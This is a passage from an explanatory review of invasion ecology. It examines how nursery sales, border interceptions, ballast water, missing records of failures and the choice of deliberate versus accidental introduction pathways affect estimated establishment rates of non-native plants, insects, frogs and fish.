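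New Zealand shows the same pattern for ornamental plants that became weeds of natural areas. Bufford and Hulme traced 254 of these weeds through catalogues from 1866 to 1992 and found that nurseries had sold them earlier and for longer than other ornamentals (*Ornamental environmental weeds were marketed earlier and for longer than non-weeds*, 2023).

The British study *A century of the ornamental plant trade*, by Dehnen-Schmutz, Touza and colleagues, followed 506 species through catalogues at 20-year intervals from 1885 to 1985, and compared those that had begun to grow wild with those still unknown outside cultivation. Species that were often on sale, or whose seed was cheap, were more likely to escape, and the link was stronger 20 years after the catalogue date than at the time. We would expect this delay if sales lead to escapes, but it is harder to explain if nurseries were simply stocking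 plants that already grew wild.

### Separating sales from the plants themselves

Gardeners like plants that survive the local winter and grow with little care. These plants sell well, and they are also the most likely to survive without cultivation. Ecologists call the uneven choice of species for import introduction bias. Palit and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Maurel and colleagues as one of the few others that have tried to separate the effects of this bias from those of the plants' own traits.

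The Canberra study used path analysis, which splits the link between a trait and naturalisation into a direct part and a part that runs through people's planting decisions. Plants that tolerate temperatures below −5 °C naturalised more often in Canberra, where winter nights regularly fall below −2 °C. The analysis attributed this to people planting hardy species earlier and in larger numbers, and found no direct effect of hardiness.

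Palit and colleagues are rightly wary of this result. Gardeners knew that tender plants would die in Canberra, so they presumably never planted many. To tell whether hardiness itself matters, we would need a good number of tender species that people planted by the thousand anyway, and the city probably had very few. Path analysis can't reliably separate the effects of two causes that nearly always occur together.

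The method works better for traits that gardeners care less about. Species with small seeds, or seeds carried by wind or animals, were more likely to naturalise even at the same level of planting. However, these results rely partly on estimates from related plants, because seed weights were missing for 47% of the species and means of dispersal for 52%.

*Historical frequency of plants in nursery catalogues predicts likelihood of naturalization* (2025) identifies three main predictors of whether a plant naturalises in New Zealand: its height, how often catalogues listed it, and how often members of its family naturalise around the world. Hardiness did not differ significantly between plants that had naturalised and those that hadn't. But the catalogues included only plants that some nursery owner thought worth selling in New Zealand, so they left out the really unsuitable ones, which would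 show the effect of hardiness best.

Kinlock and colleagues put sales and traits into the same model and found that each mattered. Shade-tolerant and long-lived plants did relatively well in heavily forested states, while short-lived plants that need sun did better where farmers had turned land into pasture. By contrast, *The horticultural trade and ornamental plant invasions in Britain* (2007) found that annuals were less likely to establish in Britain in general. The same trait can evidently help a plant in one landscape and hurt it in another.

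Time on sale and the number of catalogues explained about 13% of the variation in the American data. Adding traits and land use raised this to between 14% and 19%, depending on the model. Allowing for unmeasured differences between species raised it to about half, so species differ in important ways that neither the sales records nor the chosen traits capture. The model also left out climate. If plants that suit the American climate appeared in more catalogues, some of the apparent effect of catalogues is due to climate.

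Any effect of price is similarly hard to isolate. *A century of ornamental plant trade reveals consistently lower prices* (2026) reports that naturalised plants in New Zealand had sold for NZ$4.72 less on average than plants that never naturalised, after allowing for the difference between woody and soft-stemmed plants. Low prices may have led to more sales and so to more escapes. But plants are cheap partly because they are easy to propagate, which may also help them establish in the wild.

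Gardeners can even change the plant. *Rhododendron ponticum* probably reached Britain from Spain in 1763, when it was expensive and writers described it as not fully hardy. Dehnen-Schmutz and Williamson, in *Rhododendron ponticum in Britain and Ireland*, trace how artificial and natural selection, and crosses with rhododendrons from the Appalachians and elsewhere, made it hardier. By the middle and late nineteenth century it was cheap, and landowners planted it for ornament, as cover for game and as rootstock for other rhododendrons. It is now the most expensive alien plant problem for conservation in Britain and Ireland. If we counted only its years on sale, we would attribute its success to time and miss that the plant that escaped was hardier than the one that first arrived.

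The catalogue studies show that popular garden plants escape more often. No one has assigned garden plants to towns at random, the way researchers assigned insects to release sites, but the experiments on release size make it likely that popularity is part of the reason. How much it contributes is still unclear.

### The wait before escape

A tree may need decades to reach full seed production, and its seeds may need a rare good year or newly cleared ground. In New Zealand, the plants that had naturalised by 2020 did so on average 60 years after they first appeared in a catalogue, according to *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times*. Those that invaded natural areas took less time than the rest, and how often they were sold didn't explain the difference.

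Such delays make an early count misleading. If each species in a large group grows in 1,000 gardens, with the same 1 in 100,000 chance per plant per year as before, about 10% of the species will have naturalised after ten years, which appears to fit the tens rule. The figure rises to 39% after 50 years and 63% after a century, with no change in the plants.

New imports also lower the rate. If 400 of 1,000 old garden species have naturalised, the rate is 40%. Importing another 1,000 species this year lowers it to 20%, because none of them has had time to naturalise. Ecologists use the term invasion debt for the species already present that will naturalise later.

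The average delay underestimates the true delay because it leaves out plants that have not yet escaped. New Zealand's 60-year average comes from the 340 species that had escaped, and the other 1,055 had no delay to measure. A plant first sold in 1980 could be included only if it escaped within 40 years. In the invented group above, the true average delay is about 100 years, but a botanist who checked after 60 years would find an average of only 27 years among the species that had escaped.

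*Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. The method can also include garden plants that haven't escaped, by recording that each has gone at least a certain number of years without escaping. The paper applies it to British records and argues that a growing plant trade has two opposing effects on the invasion debt. It brings in more species that could escape later, which increases the debt, but more planting also shortens the time before species escape, which reduces it.

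Naturalised plants can also take a long time to start spreading. Robeck, Essl and colleagues studied this second delay in 3,505 species across nine regions. The longest they found was 320 years, for the sycamore maple in the United Kingdom, according to UC Davis. The delay doesn't affect the establishment rate, because the plants are already established, but botanists can easily overlook a population that stays small for centuries.

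In *Naturalization of ornamental plant species in public green spaces and private gardens*, Mayer, Haeuser and colleagues surveyed 50 public and 61 private gardens in Radolfzell, a small city in southern Germany. They point out that most introduced garden plants have not naturalised where they grow, but that many have invaded elsewhere and might do so locally as the climate changes. New Zealand began to restrict imports of ornamental plants only in the last 30 years. That is about half the average delay between introduction and naturalisation there, so many of the species that arrived before the restrictions may still naturalise.

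## Stowaways, contaminants and unrecorded failures

A nursery catalogue lists the shrubs that stayed in the garden along with those that escaped, but nobody keeps such a list for accidental arrivals. If a game agency releases 500 quail and they all disappear, a report and some leg bands may survive, whereas nobody knows about a beetle that crawls out of a crate and dies on the dock. Beetles that establish are usually found eventually, so records of accidental arrivals include at least some of the successes but leave out the failures.

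Ecologists have used two partial substitutes for records of failed accidental arrivals. Quarantine officers record some of their interceptions, which are pests found in cargo, and biologists sample the ballast water that ships take on for stability and later discharge. Both sources include species that travelled but never established a population.

### Ants and beetles caught at the border

Suarez, Holway and Ward (2005), in *The role of opportunity in the unintentional introduction of nonnative ants*, studied ants that US inspectors had picked off imported plants between 1927 and 1985. The ants were stored in the Smithsonian's natural history museum, mostly unidentified, in containers labelled with the ports of departure and entry. Two of the researchers spent years identifying them, according to the University of Illinois' *Give a visiting ant a nice place to stay*. The 394 records covered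 232 species, of which 28 (12%) now have established populations in the United States.

The 12% resembles the tens rule, but it isn't quite an establishment rate. Inspectors caught these ants before they could settle, so the records list the species that were travelling, whether or not any got loose. To treat the figure as an establishment rate, we have to assume that other ants of each species got past the inspectors. That is likely for species that were caught often, but at least 70 of the 232 species must appear only once in the 394 records.

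Suarez and colleagues could determine the nesting habits of 156 of the species. Ants were more likely to establish if they nested in the ground, or if they nested in trees but didn't depend on particular kinds of tree from their native range. The number of times a species arrived also mattered, but many species that had the opportunity to establish did not.

New Zealand has similar records for bark and ambrosia beetles, which bore into wood and travel in crates, pallets and the timber that braces cargo. *Interception frequency of exotic bark and ambrosia beetles* (Brockerhoff, Bain and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 1,505 interceptions from 1950 to 2000, which included 103 species. Five of these have established in New Zealand, a rate of 5%. Another six species have established there without appearing in the records, although at least three of them arrived before the records began. Counting all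 six as both arrivals and establishments raises the rate to 11 of 109, or 10%.

### What inspectors miss

New Zealand's officers usually examined about 10% of consignments, so most infested cargo went through unseen. The number of specimens fell sharply in 1999 and 2000 because the ministry had decided to fumigate all infested imports without identifying the insects.

Even an inspected shipment can be infested. The European Food Safety Authority's *Response to a report published by the Office for Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that inspectors typically take a sample large enough to detect an infestation of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For fruit, this means checking about 300 pieces. If only one piece in 10,000 is infested, the sample has a 3% chance of including an infested piece. At that rate, a shipment of a million pieces would contain about 100 infested ones and pass inspection 97%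 of the time.

A Dutch government office argued that the authority's estimates of how much infested fruit reaches Europe must be too high, because inspectors in the Netherlands found far fewer infested fruits than the estimates implied. The authority replied that such comparisons aren't valid without reliable, standardised detection data. This reply is reasonable, but it also means border inspections can't easily show whether the estimates are right.

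Ants are also hard to find because they can travel in very small numbers. *Forecasting alien species establishment and source regions*, a 2025 study of the risk to Japan, notes that many litter- and soil-dwelling species can travel as a single queen or a tiny colony in a large volume of cargo, where current screening cannot detect them. A single queen may be enough to found a population.

Estimating arrivals from interceptions often involves guesswork. *Risk assessment of Phlyctinus callosus for the EU* (2024) estimated how often cut flowers might bring one species of weevil to Europe. It used records from Narita Airport in Japan, where officers had found weevils in 1,696 consignments between 1978 and 2016 and identified 82 of the weevils as this species. Those 82 might have come from 82 consignments or from just a few, so the assessment assumed the maximum of 82, or about one in 21 of the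 consignments with weevils.

### Do frequent arrivals establish more often?

Interception counts may still show which species arrive most often, even if they badly underestimate total arrivals. Using New Zealand data alone, Brockerhoff and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often inspectors caught a beetle species and whether it established. With only 11 established species, they could easily have missed a relationship. They therefore combined New Zealand and US interceptions of true bark beetles and checked whether each species had established anywhere outside its native range.

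| Share of all interceptions | Species | Established somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3% | 11 | 82% |
| 1% to 3% | 10 | 70% |
| 0.5% to 1% | 10 | 10% |
| Less than 0.5% | 70 | 16% |

Some of these successes may be errors. Quarantine officers had given specimens to museums, and later authors sometimes mistook them for evidence of a wild population. When Brockerhoff and colleagues removed the unverified cases, the rate for the most frequently intercepted beetles fell from 82% to 63%, still well above the rate for the rest.

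Cause and effect are as hard to separate here as they were for New Zealand's birds. A beetle that has established in several countries can travel from any of them, so inspectors will catch it more often. For example, the pine bark beetle *Hylurgus ligniperda* is native to Europe, Asia and North Africa, but most of the beetles of this species intercepted in New Zealand came from Australia and Chile, where it had already established.

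Accidental arrivals often seem to come from places where the species had itself been introduced. Bertelsmeier, Ollier and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent bridgehead effects accelerate global alien ant spread*, analysed 4,533 interceptions of ants in the United States and New Zealand. About 76% of the US interceptions and 88% of those in New Zealand came from countries where the ant had itself been introduced. Ant species that inspectors caught more often were more likely to have established, and species established on more continents were caught more often. The paper describes this as a feedback loop in which each new population becomes a source of further arrivals.

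Trade therefore selects species unintentionally. Ships tend to carry ants that have already survived in other ports, much as a game agency chooses birds it expects to survive. Species that arrive often may succeed partly because they are hardy, not only because they arrive often. Bertelsmeier and colleagues' data can't provide an establishment rate either, because the data include only ants already established somewhere outside their native range.

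Researchers disagree on how useful interception counts are. *Worldwide border interceptions provide a window into human-mediated global insect movement* (Turner, Brockerhoff and Bertelsmeier) found that the insects inspectors catch most often in one region tend to be common in others as well, despite different inspection methods. This suggests that the counts reflect real differences in how often species travel. But *Entry of exotic insects into Australia* (Caley, Ingram and De Barro, 2015) compared border records from 1986 to 2005 with the beetles, bugs, moths and flies that got into the country, and found that detection at the border poorly predicted which ones succeeded. Both findings can be correct, since the counts may measure traffic fairly well while survival depends mostly on other things.

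### Species that nobody intercepted

Established species that are missing from inspectors' records must have arrived without being caught, so they can help researchers estimate how many others arrive unseen. Brockerhoff, Kimberley and colleagues (2014) did this in *Predicting how altering propagule pressure changes establishment rates of biological invaders*, using 13,828 interceptions of 444 species of bark beetles and longhorned beetles in the United States and New Zealand.

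*Pathway-level risk analysis* (Leung, Springborn and colleagues, 2014) estimated the total pool at 2,468 species, more than five times the number that inspectors had found. Between 1909 and 2008, 21 species from these two groups established in the United States; 18 of them appear in the interception records and three do not. A species that inspectors never catch probably arrives rarely, and so has little chance of establishing. For three such species to have established, a great many undetected species must have been arriving.

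The establishment rate for these beetles could be about 4% (18 of 444) or under 1% (21 of 2,468). The second figure depends heavily on three species, so the true pool could be much smaller or larger.

Another approach is to count every species in the region that cargo comes from. *Depletion of heterogeneous source species pools predicts future invasion rates* (Liebhold, Brockerhoff and Kimberley, 2017) does this for bark and ambrosia beetles in Europe and Asia. The table shows how much the rates for accidental arrivals depend on what researchers count.

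| Which species count | Number | Established | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants intercepted at US ports | 232 | 28 in the US | 12% |
| Bark and ambrosia beetles intercepted in New Zealand | 103 | 5 in New Zealand | 5% |
| All such beetles native to Europe | 225 | 16 in the US | 7% |
| All such beetles native to Asia | 655 | 32 in the US | 5% |
| Bark and longhorned beetles thought to travel in trade | 2,468 | 21 in the US | 0.9% |

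US inspectors had caught only 69 of the 225 European species. If all 16 established species were among those 69, the establishment rate would be 23% for intercepted species, compared with 7% for all 225. The rate can be close to zero when the count includes species that may never have arrived. Liebhold and colleagues note that only 55 of roughly 90,000 insect species native to North America, or 0.06%, have established in Japan, but most of the others have probably never reached it.

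The number of species that established is uncertain too. Liebhold and colleagues list 48 bark and ambrosia beetles from Europe and Asia that have established in the United States, while Leung and colleagues list 21 bark, ambrosia and longhorned beetles combined. The second list covers a shorter period, but most of the Asian species arrived during that period, so the two groups presumably used different criteria.

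### Small chances and many arrivals

Accidental arrivals can produce many established species even if each arrival has a very low chance of success. Suppose that each insect that reaches a country has a one-in-a-million chance of founding a lasting population, and that 1,000 species arrive over a century, most of them rarely.

| Species | Arrivals per species | Chance that each species establishes | Expected number established |
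|---|---|---|---|
| 10 common | 1,000,000 | 63% | 6.3 |
| 90 less common | 100,000 | 10% | 8.6 |
| 900 rare | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9 |

About 16 of the 1,000 species establish from nearly 20 million insects. If inspectors catch only the 100 most common species, the establishment rate appears to be 15%. If they identified all 1,000, it would be 1.6%. An ecologist who compared the ten common species with the 900 rare ones might conclude that the common ones were much better at establishing, although each insect had the same chance.

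Real traffic also carries some species far more often than others. Of the 5,888 interceptions of European bark beetles at US ports, 1,140 were of a single species. The curve that Liebhold and colleagues fitted to these records implies that the median of the 225 species travels about one four-thousandth as often as the most common.

Because of this unevenness, reducing arrivals doesn't reduce establishments in proportion. Halving all arrivals in the invented country would lower the number of established species from about 16 to 9, or by 44%. Establishments among the ten common species would fall by only 38%, because these species arrive so often that many would establish anyway. Brockerhoff and colleagues concluded from their 2014 model that treatments of wood and other cargo must be highly effective to lower the number of invasions substantially, especially if trade keeps growing.

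Leung and colleagues projected the effect of the international standard that requires exporters to heat or fumigate wooden packaging. After it came into force, inspectors found 52% fewer infestations. In the main projection, 314 species of wood-boring insects would establish in the United States by 2050 without the standard, and the standard would prevent 105 of these establishments. Cutting arrivals by about half would therefore prevent about a third of establishments.

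The invented country leaves out the Allee effect. Insects that arrive one at a time in different ports may never find a mate, in which case a million separate arrivals could all fail. Liebhold and colleagues allow for this by writing the chance that a species establishes in a given year as

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N^c)

where N is how often the species arrives relative to the commonest one, and p is the commonest one's chance of establishing that year. If c equals 1, each arrival has an independent chance. If c is above 1, rare arrivals do disproportionately badly, as they would with an Allee effect. The earlier study had estimated c at 0.96 for bark beetles, so on average the simple formula fits well.

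Some species are exceptions to that average. The European spruce bark beetle is one of the species that inspectors in North America catch most often, but it has never established there. Liebhold and colleagues suggest that it needs large numbers to establish because the beetles colonise trees by attacking them together. Differences between species may also mask Allee effects in the estimate of c, since a few very hardy species that establish from rare arrivals would lower it.

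### Ballast water

Ballast water seems easier to study than cargo because biologists can measure how many organisms it contains. Regulators wanted to use these measurements to limit the number of living organisms per cubic metre of discharged water. To predict the limit's effect, they needed to know how the number of organisms discharged relates to the chance that a species establishes.

The National Academies' *Sources of Variation Influencing the Probability of Invasion and Establishment*, a chapter from a report on ballast water, accepts that releasing more organisms generally raises the chance of establishment, but gives no single curve relating the two. It writes that chance as a function of propagule pressure and a second term for everything else that affects survival and reproduction. The second term can outweigh the first. If a ship discharges freshwater animals into a salty bay,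 they will usually all die, however many there are. For this reason, ships may exchange their ballast water in mid-ocean, so that they later release ocean species into coastal waters that don't suit them.

A concentration is also a poor measure of how many organisms a ship releases. One ship may discharge much more water than another or visit more often. Animals on the tank walls can release larvae into the water, and biologists often don't count these animals. Many organisms die during the voyage, generally more the longer they spend in the tank, and survivors may be too starved or damaged to breed. According to the chapter, few data exist on the condition of organisms when they arrive.

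Whether animals can find mates after a ship discharges them depends on the species. A small Atlantic snail that established in San Francisco Bay broods its young and releases them as miniature adults, which stay close enough together to mate. Many other marine animals release drifting larvae, which can scatter so widely that they never settle near each other, even if the ship discharged thousands.

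The clearest evidence that supply matters comes from trades that stopped. From the 1870s to the 1920s, growers shipped oysters from the US east coast to the west coast, and many other Atlantic species came with them as contaminants. Recorded invasions by this route ended when the trade did. In the 1970s, imports of Japanese oysters brought many Pacific species to France, and recorded invasions by that route also ended when the imports stopped. These cases show that the shipments caused the introductions, but not what share of the arriving species established.

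Ballast water could produce regular invasions even if nearly every organism in it died. Suppose a ship discharges 5,000 cubic metres of water containing ten animals of one species per cubic metre. If each animal has a one in 100 million chance of founding a population, the 50,000 animals together have a 0.05% chance, so a biologist who followed a single discharge would almost certainly see it fail. But with 1,000 such discharges a year, the species has a 39% chance of establishing within a year and a 99% chance within ten.

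Biologists can overlook successful arrivals as well. The European green crab reached the US east coast in the early nineteenth century. When it began spreading north into Canada in the 1980s, people assumed the existing population was expanding, but genetic tests showed that crabs from northern Europe had arrived separately. This later introduction would not show up in a list of species, because the crab would already be on it.

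### Failures missing from release records

Records of deliberate introductions are better, but they also leave out failures. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, compared data on birds in these two places with data from an earlier study and concluded that missing information about failed introductions had made the establishment rate look too high. People are also more likely to report species that become invasive than those that don't, which inflates the share of established species that appear to become invasive. Williamson was defending his own tens rule, but these reporting biases exist whether or not the rule is right.

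Unrecorded failures can make the establishment rate look much higher than it is. If a list includes all 50 successful introductions but only 50 of the failures, it gives a rate of 50%, and the true rate is lower.

| Unrecorded failures | All introductions | True establishment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 150 | 33% |
| 150 | 250 | 20% |
| 400 | 500 | 10% |

The rate would be 10% only if 400 of the 450 failures, or eight out of nine, had gone unrecorded. Whether this is plausible depends on who made the introductions. The reptile and amphibian data described earlier would need about 8,300 more failures to reach 10%. Pet owners could easily have released thousands of animals in places where nobody recorded the species. But the rate for New Zealand's birds would fall to 10% only if settlers had released another 220 species without leaving any record of them, which is hard to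 believe because that is more species than breed in Britain.

### How missing failures change the comparison

Odds show the effect on a comparison between pathways more clearly than rates do. If every success is on the list, the true odds are the recorded odds multiplied by the share of failures recorded. In the example above, the recorded odds are 1 and one failure in nine was recorded, so the true odds are one in nine, a rate of 10%.

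If people record the same share of failures for both pathways, counting the missing failures lowers both establishment rates but leaves the odds ratio unchanged. For example, recorded rates of 50% for deliberate introductions and 20% for accidental ones would fall to 10% and about 3% if each list included only one failure in nine. The odds of establishment would be four times as high for deliberate introductions in both cases.

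Historical lists probably include a larger share of failed releases than of failed accidental arrivals, because a stowaway can die unnoticed. The lists therefore exaggerate the establishment rate of accidental arrivals more than that of deliberate introductions. If deliberate introductions still have the higher rate in such a list, the true gap is probably wider. Unnoticed successes have the opposite effect, because an established beetle that arrived by accident is easier to miss than an established pheasant that was released on purpose.

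The bias can reverse when researchers take the two rates from different sources. Interception records include many accidental arrivals that failed to establish, while a historical list of releases may include mainly the successes. Deliberate introductions would then appear to succeed more often even if the true rates were equal.

Among the freshwater fish in Ruesink's study, those that people wanted to live wild had a success rate of 76%, compared with 57% for those they farmed or used without stating that aim. If the second group's records were complete, unrecorded failures could explain the whole gap only if the first group had 167 of them, on top of the 122 recorded. That would mean people recorded failures less than half as often for the first group as for the second. This seems unlikely, because an agency that wants a fish to establish has more reason to check whether it did.

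The gap for insects is less secure. About 33% of the insects that specialists released against pests established, compared with 12% of the ant species intercepted at US ports. For unrecorded failures alone to explain the gap, the specialists would have to have recorded only about a quarter of theirs, which is hard to believe because their programmes quarantine and test each species before releasing it. But some of the intercepted ant species may never have got past the inspectors, and those don't belong in an establishment rate. If only 84 of the 232 species got past, including the 28 that established, the rate for ants would also be 33%.

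## Studies that compare pathways within one data set

The rates for pest-control insects and for ants caught at ports come from different kinds of records. It is fairer to take deliberate and accidental arrivals from one list and apply one definition of success to both. Some studies of plants, frogs and toads do this, and one study of fish nearly does.

Even within one data set, deliberate introductions could establish more often than accidental arrivals for several reasons, most of which Alpert (2006) describes in *The advantages and disadvantages of being introduced*. People who introduce a species on purpose often start with many individuals. If they bring stock from several places, crosses between the populations may produce fitter offspring. They also choose species for their usefulness, which may favour those that grow and reproduce quickly, and they may take them to suitable habitat.

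Selection can also work against deliberate introductions. Alpert suggests that fast-growing species may cope badly with extreme weather, so some populations could flourish for years and then collapse. Accidental transport also favours some species over others. A weed of ploughed fields is more likely than a forest orchid to end up in a sack of grain, and the grain will probably carry it to a place with more ploughed fields. This would help accidental arrivals and could hide part of any advantage of deliberate introductions.

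### Plants in the Czech Republic

In *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success*, Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl (2011) compared four pathways by which 1,007 plant species reached the Czech Republic after 1500. They counted a species as a release if people had sown or planted it in the wild, and they classed each species as casual, naturalised or invasive. The table includes invasive species among the naturalised ones, because a plant has to establish before it can invade.

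| Pathway | Species | Naturalised | Share naturalised | Share invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 93 | 42 | 45% | 20% |
| Escape | 599 | 155 | 26% | 8% |
| Contaminant | 443 | 76 | 17% | 5% |
| Stowaway | 254 | 50 | 20% | 5% |

The odds of naturalising were about four times as high for releases as for contaminants. Escapes had only 1.4 times the odds of stowaways, although people had imported the escaped plants on purpose. Most of the advantage therefore belonged to species that people planted in the wild. Releases also produced 19 invasive species, whereas Pyšek and colleagues expected about seven if pathway made no difference. The counts for escapes and stowaways were close to the expected numbers.

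Pyšek and colleagues conclude that success falls as direct human help decreases, from release to escape to contaminant to stowaway. But stowaways did slightly better than contaminants, which doesn't fit that order. People can help contaminants a good deal by accident. For example, when weed seeds travel in crop seed, the farmer sows them in large numbers on prepared soil, and the weeds develop on the same schedule as the crop.

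Every species in the sample had already been found outside cultivation, so the 26% for escapes is the establishment rate among escaped plants, which the nursery catalogues could not provide. It excludes garden plants that never escaped. Species sown in the wild don't have to escape first, so the difference in establishment rates between planting in the wild and planting in a garden is larger than the difference between 45% and 26%.

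The sample also leaves out plants that sprouted and died before a botanist saw them. Botanists usually miss more failures among accidental arrivals than among deliberate introductions. But Czech records of contaminants rose sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, and Pyšek and colleagues think this was probably because of a new research department that studied plants in human-made habitats. Its botanists presumably found many short-lived weeds that others would have overlooked. Pyšek and colleagues argue that such fluctuations don't affect their results because they used cumulative totals, but those totals would still include the extra casual weeds. Thorough searching may therefore have lowered the establishment rate for contaminants more than for releases.

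Many species arrived in more than one way and count under each pathway, so the 1,007 species produce 1,389 entries. This tends to make the pathways look more alike. Suppose 100 species arrive only as escapes and 30 naturalise, 100 arrive only as contaminants and 10 naturalise, and 50 arrive both ways and 20 naturalise. Counting the 50 under both pathways gives rates of 33% for escapes and 20% for contaminants. Among species that arrived in only one way, the rates are 30% and 10%.

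Deliberately introduced species also had more time to establish. The median arrival dates for released and escaped species were 17 to 28 years earlier than those for the accidental pathways. To check whether this mattered, Pyšek and colleagues divided the 664 species with known dates into those first recorded before and after 1900. The differences between pathways did not depend significantly on the period. Comparing only two periods is a coarse test, but a lead of two or three decades seems too short to explain a fourfold difference in odds.

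Pyšek and colleagues describe the pattern as global, citing figures from other regions. For example, people had deliberately introduced over 70% of the plants that naturalised in Australia between 1971 and 1995, and 65% of those in Florida. But these figures are shares of the plants that naturalised, so they don't measure establishment rates.

### How widely established plants spread

The advantage of deliberate introduction did not last beyond establishment. Pyšek and colleagues divided the Czech Republic into 679 map squares of about 12 by 11 km and counted how many each species occupied. The average number did not differ significantly by pathway among naturalised plants or among invasive plants.

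Contaminants even did better by one measure, the number of semi-natural habitat types they grew in. Naturalised contaminants averaged 8.6 types, compared with 3.9 for naturalised plants that arrived in other ways. Invasive contaminants also grew in more types than other invasive plants. Pyšek and colleagues suggest that contaminants spread easily by themselves and also travel around the country with the goods they arrived in.

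Another possible reason is that the 17% of contaminants that naturalised may be unusually hardy. If people helped some weaker species to establish by planting them in the wild, those species would lower the average for releases. This can't be the whole explanation, because casual contaminants, which had not established, also grew in more types of semi-natural habitat than casual escapes did (4.0 compared with 1.6).

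Riera, Pino and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of introduction pathways on the invasion success of non-native plants along environmental gradients*, studied a similar question in Catalonia. They used a 2012 survey of 632 small plots in the province of Barcelona, in which botanists found 77 species introduced after 1500. For each species they measured the area it occupied, the number of habitat types it grew in and the range of climates it tolerated there. Pathway had no detectable effect on any of these.

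This is compatible with the Czech result on naturalisation, because the survey could only include plants that were already growing wild. Riera and colleagues measured how far those plants had spread, and their finding on area agrees with the Czech one. They also left out plants whose only pathway was release, the pathway that did best in the Czech Republic. Their sample of 42 garden plants, 30 accidental arrivals and nine farm or forestry plants was small enough that they could have missed a moderate difference.

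Time since arrival was a better predictor. Riera and colleagues found that, after accounting for pathway, height, growth form, seed dispersal and other traits, an extra 62 years since arrival was associated with a 35% larger area, 19% more habitat types and a 45% wider range of climates. However, their full models explained only about 5% to 17% of the variation.

Differences in arrival time can distort comparisons between pathways in either direction. In the Czech Republic, deliberate introductions came earlier on average. In Catalonia, about half of the introduced species on the regional checklist appeared between 1985 and 2019, and gardening accounts for about 75% of those. Anyone who ignored dates there would be comparing many recent garden plants with weeds that had been spreading for centuries.

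The Catalan and Czech results on habitat can both be true, because the two studies counted different things. Riera and colleagues counted species per plot in Catalonia. In natural habitats, garden plants made up half of the introduced species in an average plot, compared with about a third on urban land and under a fifth on cropland. Pyšek and colleagues counted habitats per species. If many garden plants each grow in only one or two natural habitats, they can outnumber a few weeds that grow in nearly all of them.

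Other research on how far plants spread is also inconsistent. Riera and colleagues list three studies in which pathway had no effect on the area occupied and four in which deliberately introduced plants occupied a larger area. In their earlier study of the same region, accidental arrivals occupied more.

### Frogs, toads and fish

Rago, While and Uller (2012), in *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history*, compared introductions of frogs and toads around the world. They took their cases from a 2009 compendium by Kraus, who also worked on the larger reptile and amphibian data set described earlier. Each case is one species in one jurisdiction, such as a country, an island or a US state. The main analysis had 385 cases and 85 species. A second analysis left out body size and clutch size, which were often unknown, and so had 408 cases and 99 species.

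A case counted as intentional if people had released the species there at least once, for food, pest control, an experiment or another purpose. It counted as unintentional if the only known routes were cargo, the pet trade, the nursery trade or contaminated aquaculture stock. Escaped pet frogs therefore counted as unintentional, like stowaways, although someone had imported them on purpose.

Rago and colleagues tested combinations of ten factors, including climate match, distance from the native range, body size and the number of habitats a species uses. They also accounted for similarities between related species and between introductions to the same place. All of the best models included intention and climate match. Intentional introductions were the most likely to establish and unintentional ones the least, with cases of unknown intention in between. Introductions to islands succeeded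 more often than those to continents.

Species traits mattered much less than pathway and climate. The only trait with a noticeable effect was a free-living tadpole stage, which lowered the chance of success in one of the two analyses. Much of the variation in success came from differences between places that climate and the other factors did not explain. In Rago and colleagues' models, a place one standard deviation better than average had more than five times the odds of success.

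The definition of an intentional case may exaggerate the effect of intention. If people released a toad on an island that it had also reached in cargo, the case counts as intentional, even if the stowaways founded the population. If a single attempt of either kind has a 30% chance of success, and half of the intentional cases also include an independent accidental arrival, the cases with both have a 51% chance of success. The overall rate for intentional cases is then about 40%, compared with 30% for cases with a single accidental arrival.

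Missing failures have the opposite effect. Rago and colleagues warn that their records contain too many successes, especially among unintentional introductions. A complete record would therefore lower the success rate of accidental arrivals the most. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

The fish study by Ruesink covers only species that people moved on purpose. The odds of establishment were 2.4 times as high when people wanted the fish to live in the wild, the same as the ratio between releases and escapes among the Czech plants. A simple calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 1.9 to 3.0 for the fish and 1.5 to 3.7 for the plants, so the exact match is luck. Still, deliberate release had a similar advantage over escape in two very different groups.

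Ruesink also tested the statistical model on 445 introductions not used to build it. Of the fish it rated low risk, 40% had established, compared with 90% of those it rated high risk. Intention was only one of the model's four predictors, so a fish that people had not meant to release could still be very likely to establish.

*Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* reports a 63% establishment rate, but this can't be divided into deliberate and accidental arrivals because the paper's pathways are routes between donor and recipient countries.

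### Larger numbers

None of these comparisons includes reliable release numbers for both deliberate and accidental arrivals. Rago and colleagues added the number of introductions to their models, but this did not improve the predictions, perhaps because the records were poor. They treated intention as a rough measure of how many frogs people released, how often, and whether they chose a good time and place, so its effect could come from any of these.

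In *Climate matching drives spread rate but not establishment success*, Abellán, Tella and colleagues (2017) studied a century of bird introductions in Spain and Portugal, most of them accidental escapes of cage birds. Species were more likely to establish if more birds had got loose and if the first had got loose earlier. If larger numbers also help accidental arrivals establish, differences in the size of introductions may explain part of the gap between pathways.

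But many stowaways arrive in very small numbers. Pyšek and colleagues cite research from Antarctica, where passengers' luggage and cargo bring in over 1,400 seeds of 99 kinds of plant each season, an average of about 14 seeds per kind. Only 30% to 50% of these get into the surrounding environment, or roughly four to seven per kind. People who plant trees for landscaping or forestry can easily start with thousands.

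Species can also arrive in several ways at once. Haubrock and colleagues (2025) note that people often introduce large numbers of fish through farming, the ornamental trade and angling at the same time, while other fish escape or swim through canals. If one of these species establishes, it may be impossible to tell which route supplied the founders. Pergl and colleagues (2017), in *Troubling travellers*, found that species with several pathways were more likely to cause ecological harm. They suggest that these species may arrive in larger numbers and so establish more often.

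### Better-matched climates

People's choice of countries with a suitable climate is unlikely to fully explain the success of deliberate frog introductions. Rago and colleagues compared 14 climate variables between each species' native range and the place of introduction, and intention still mattered after they accounted for the match. Ruesink found no detectable effect of latitude in the fish data, which fits this result, although latitude is only a crude guide to climate.

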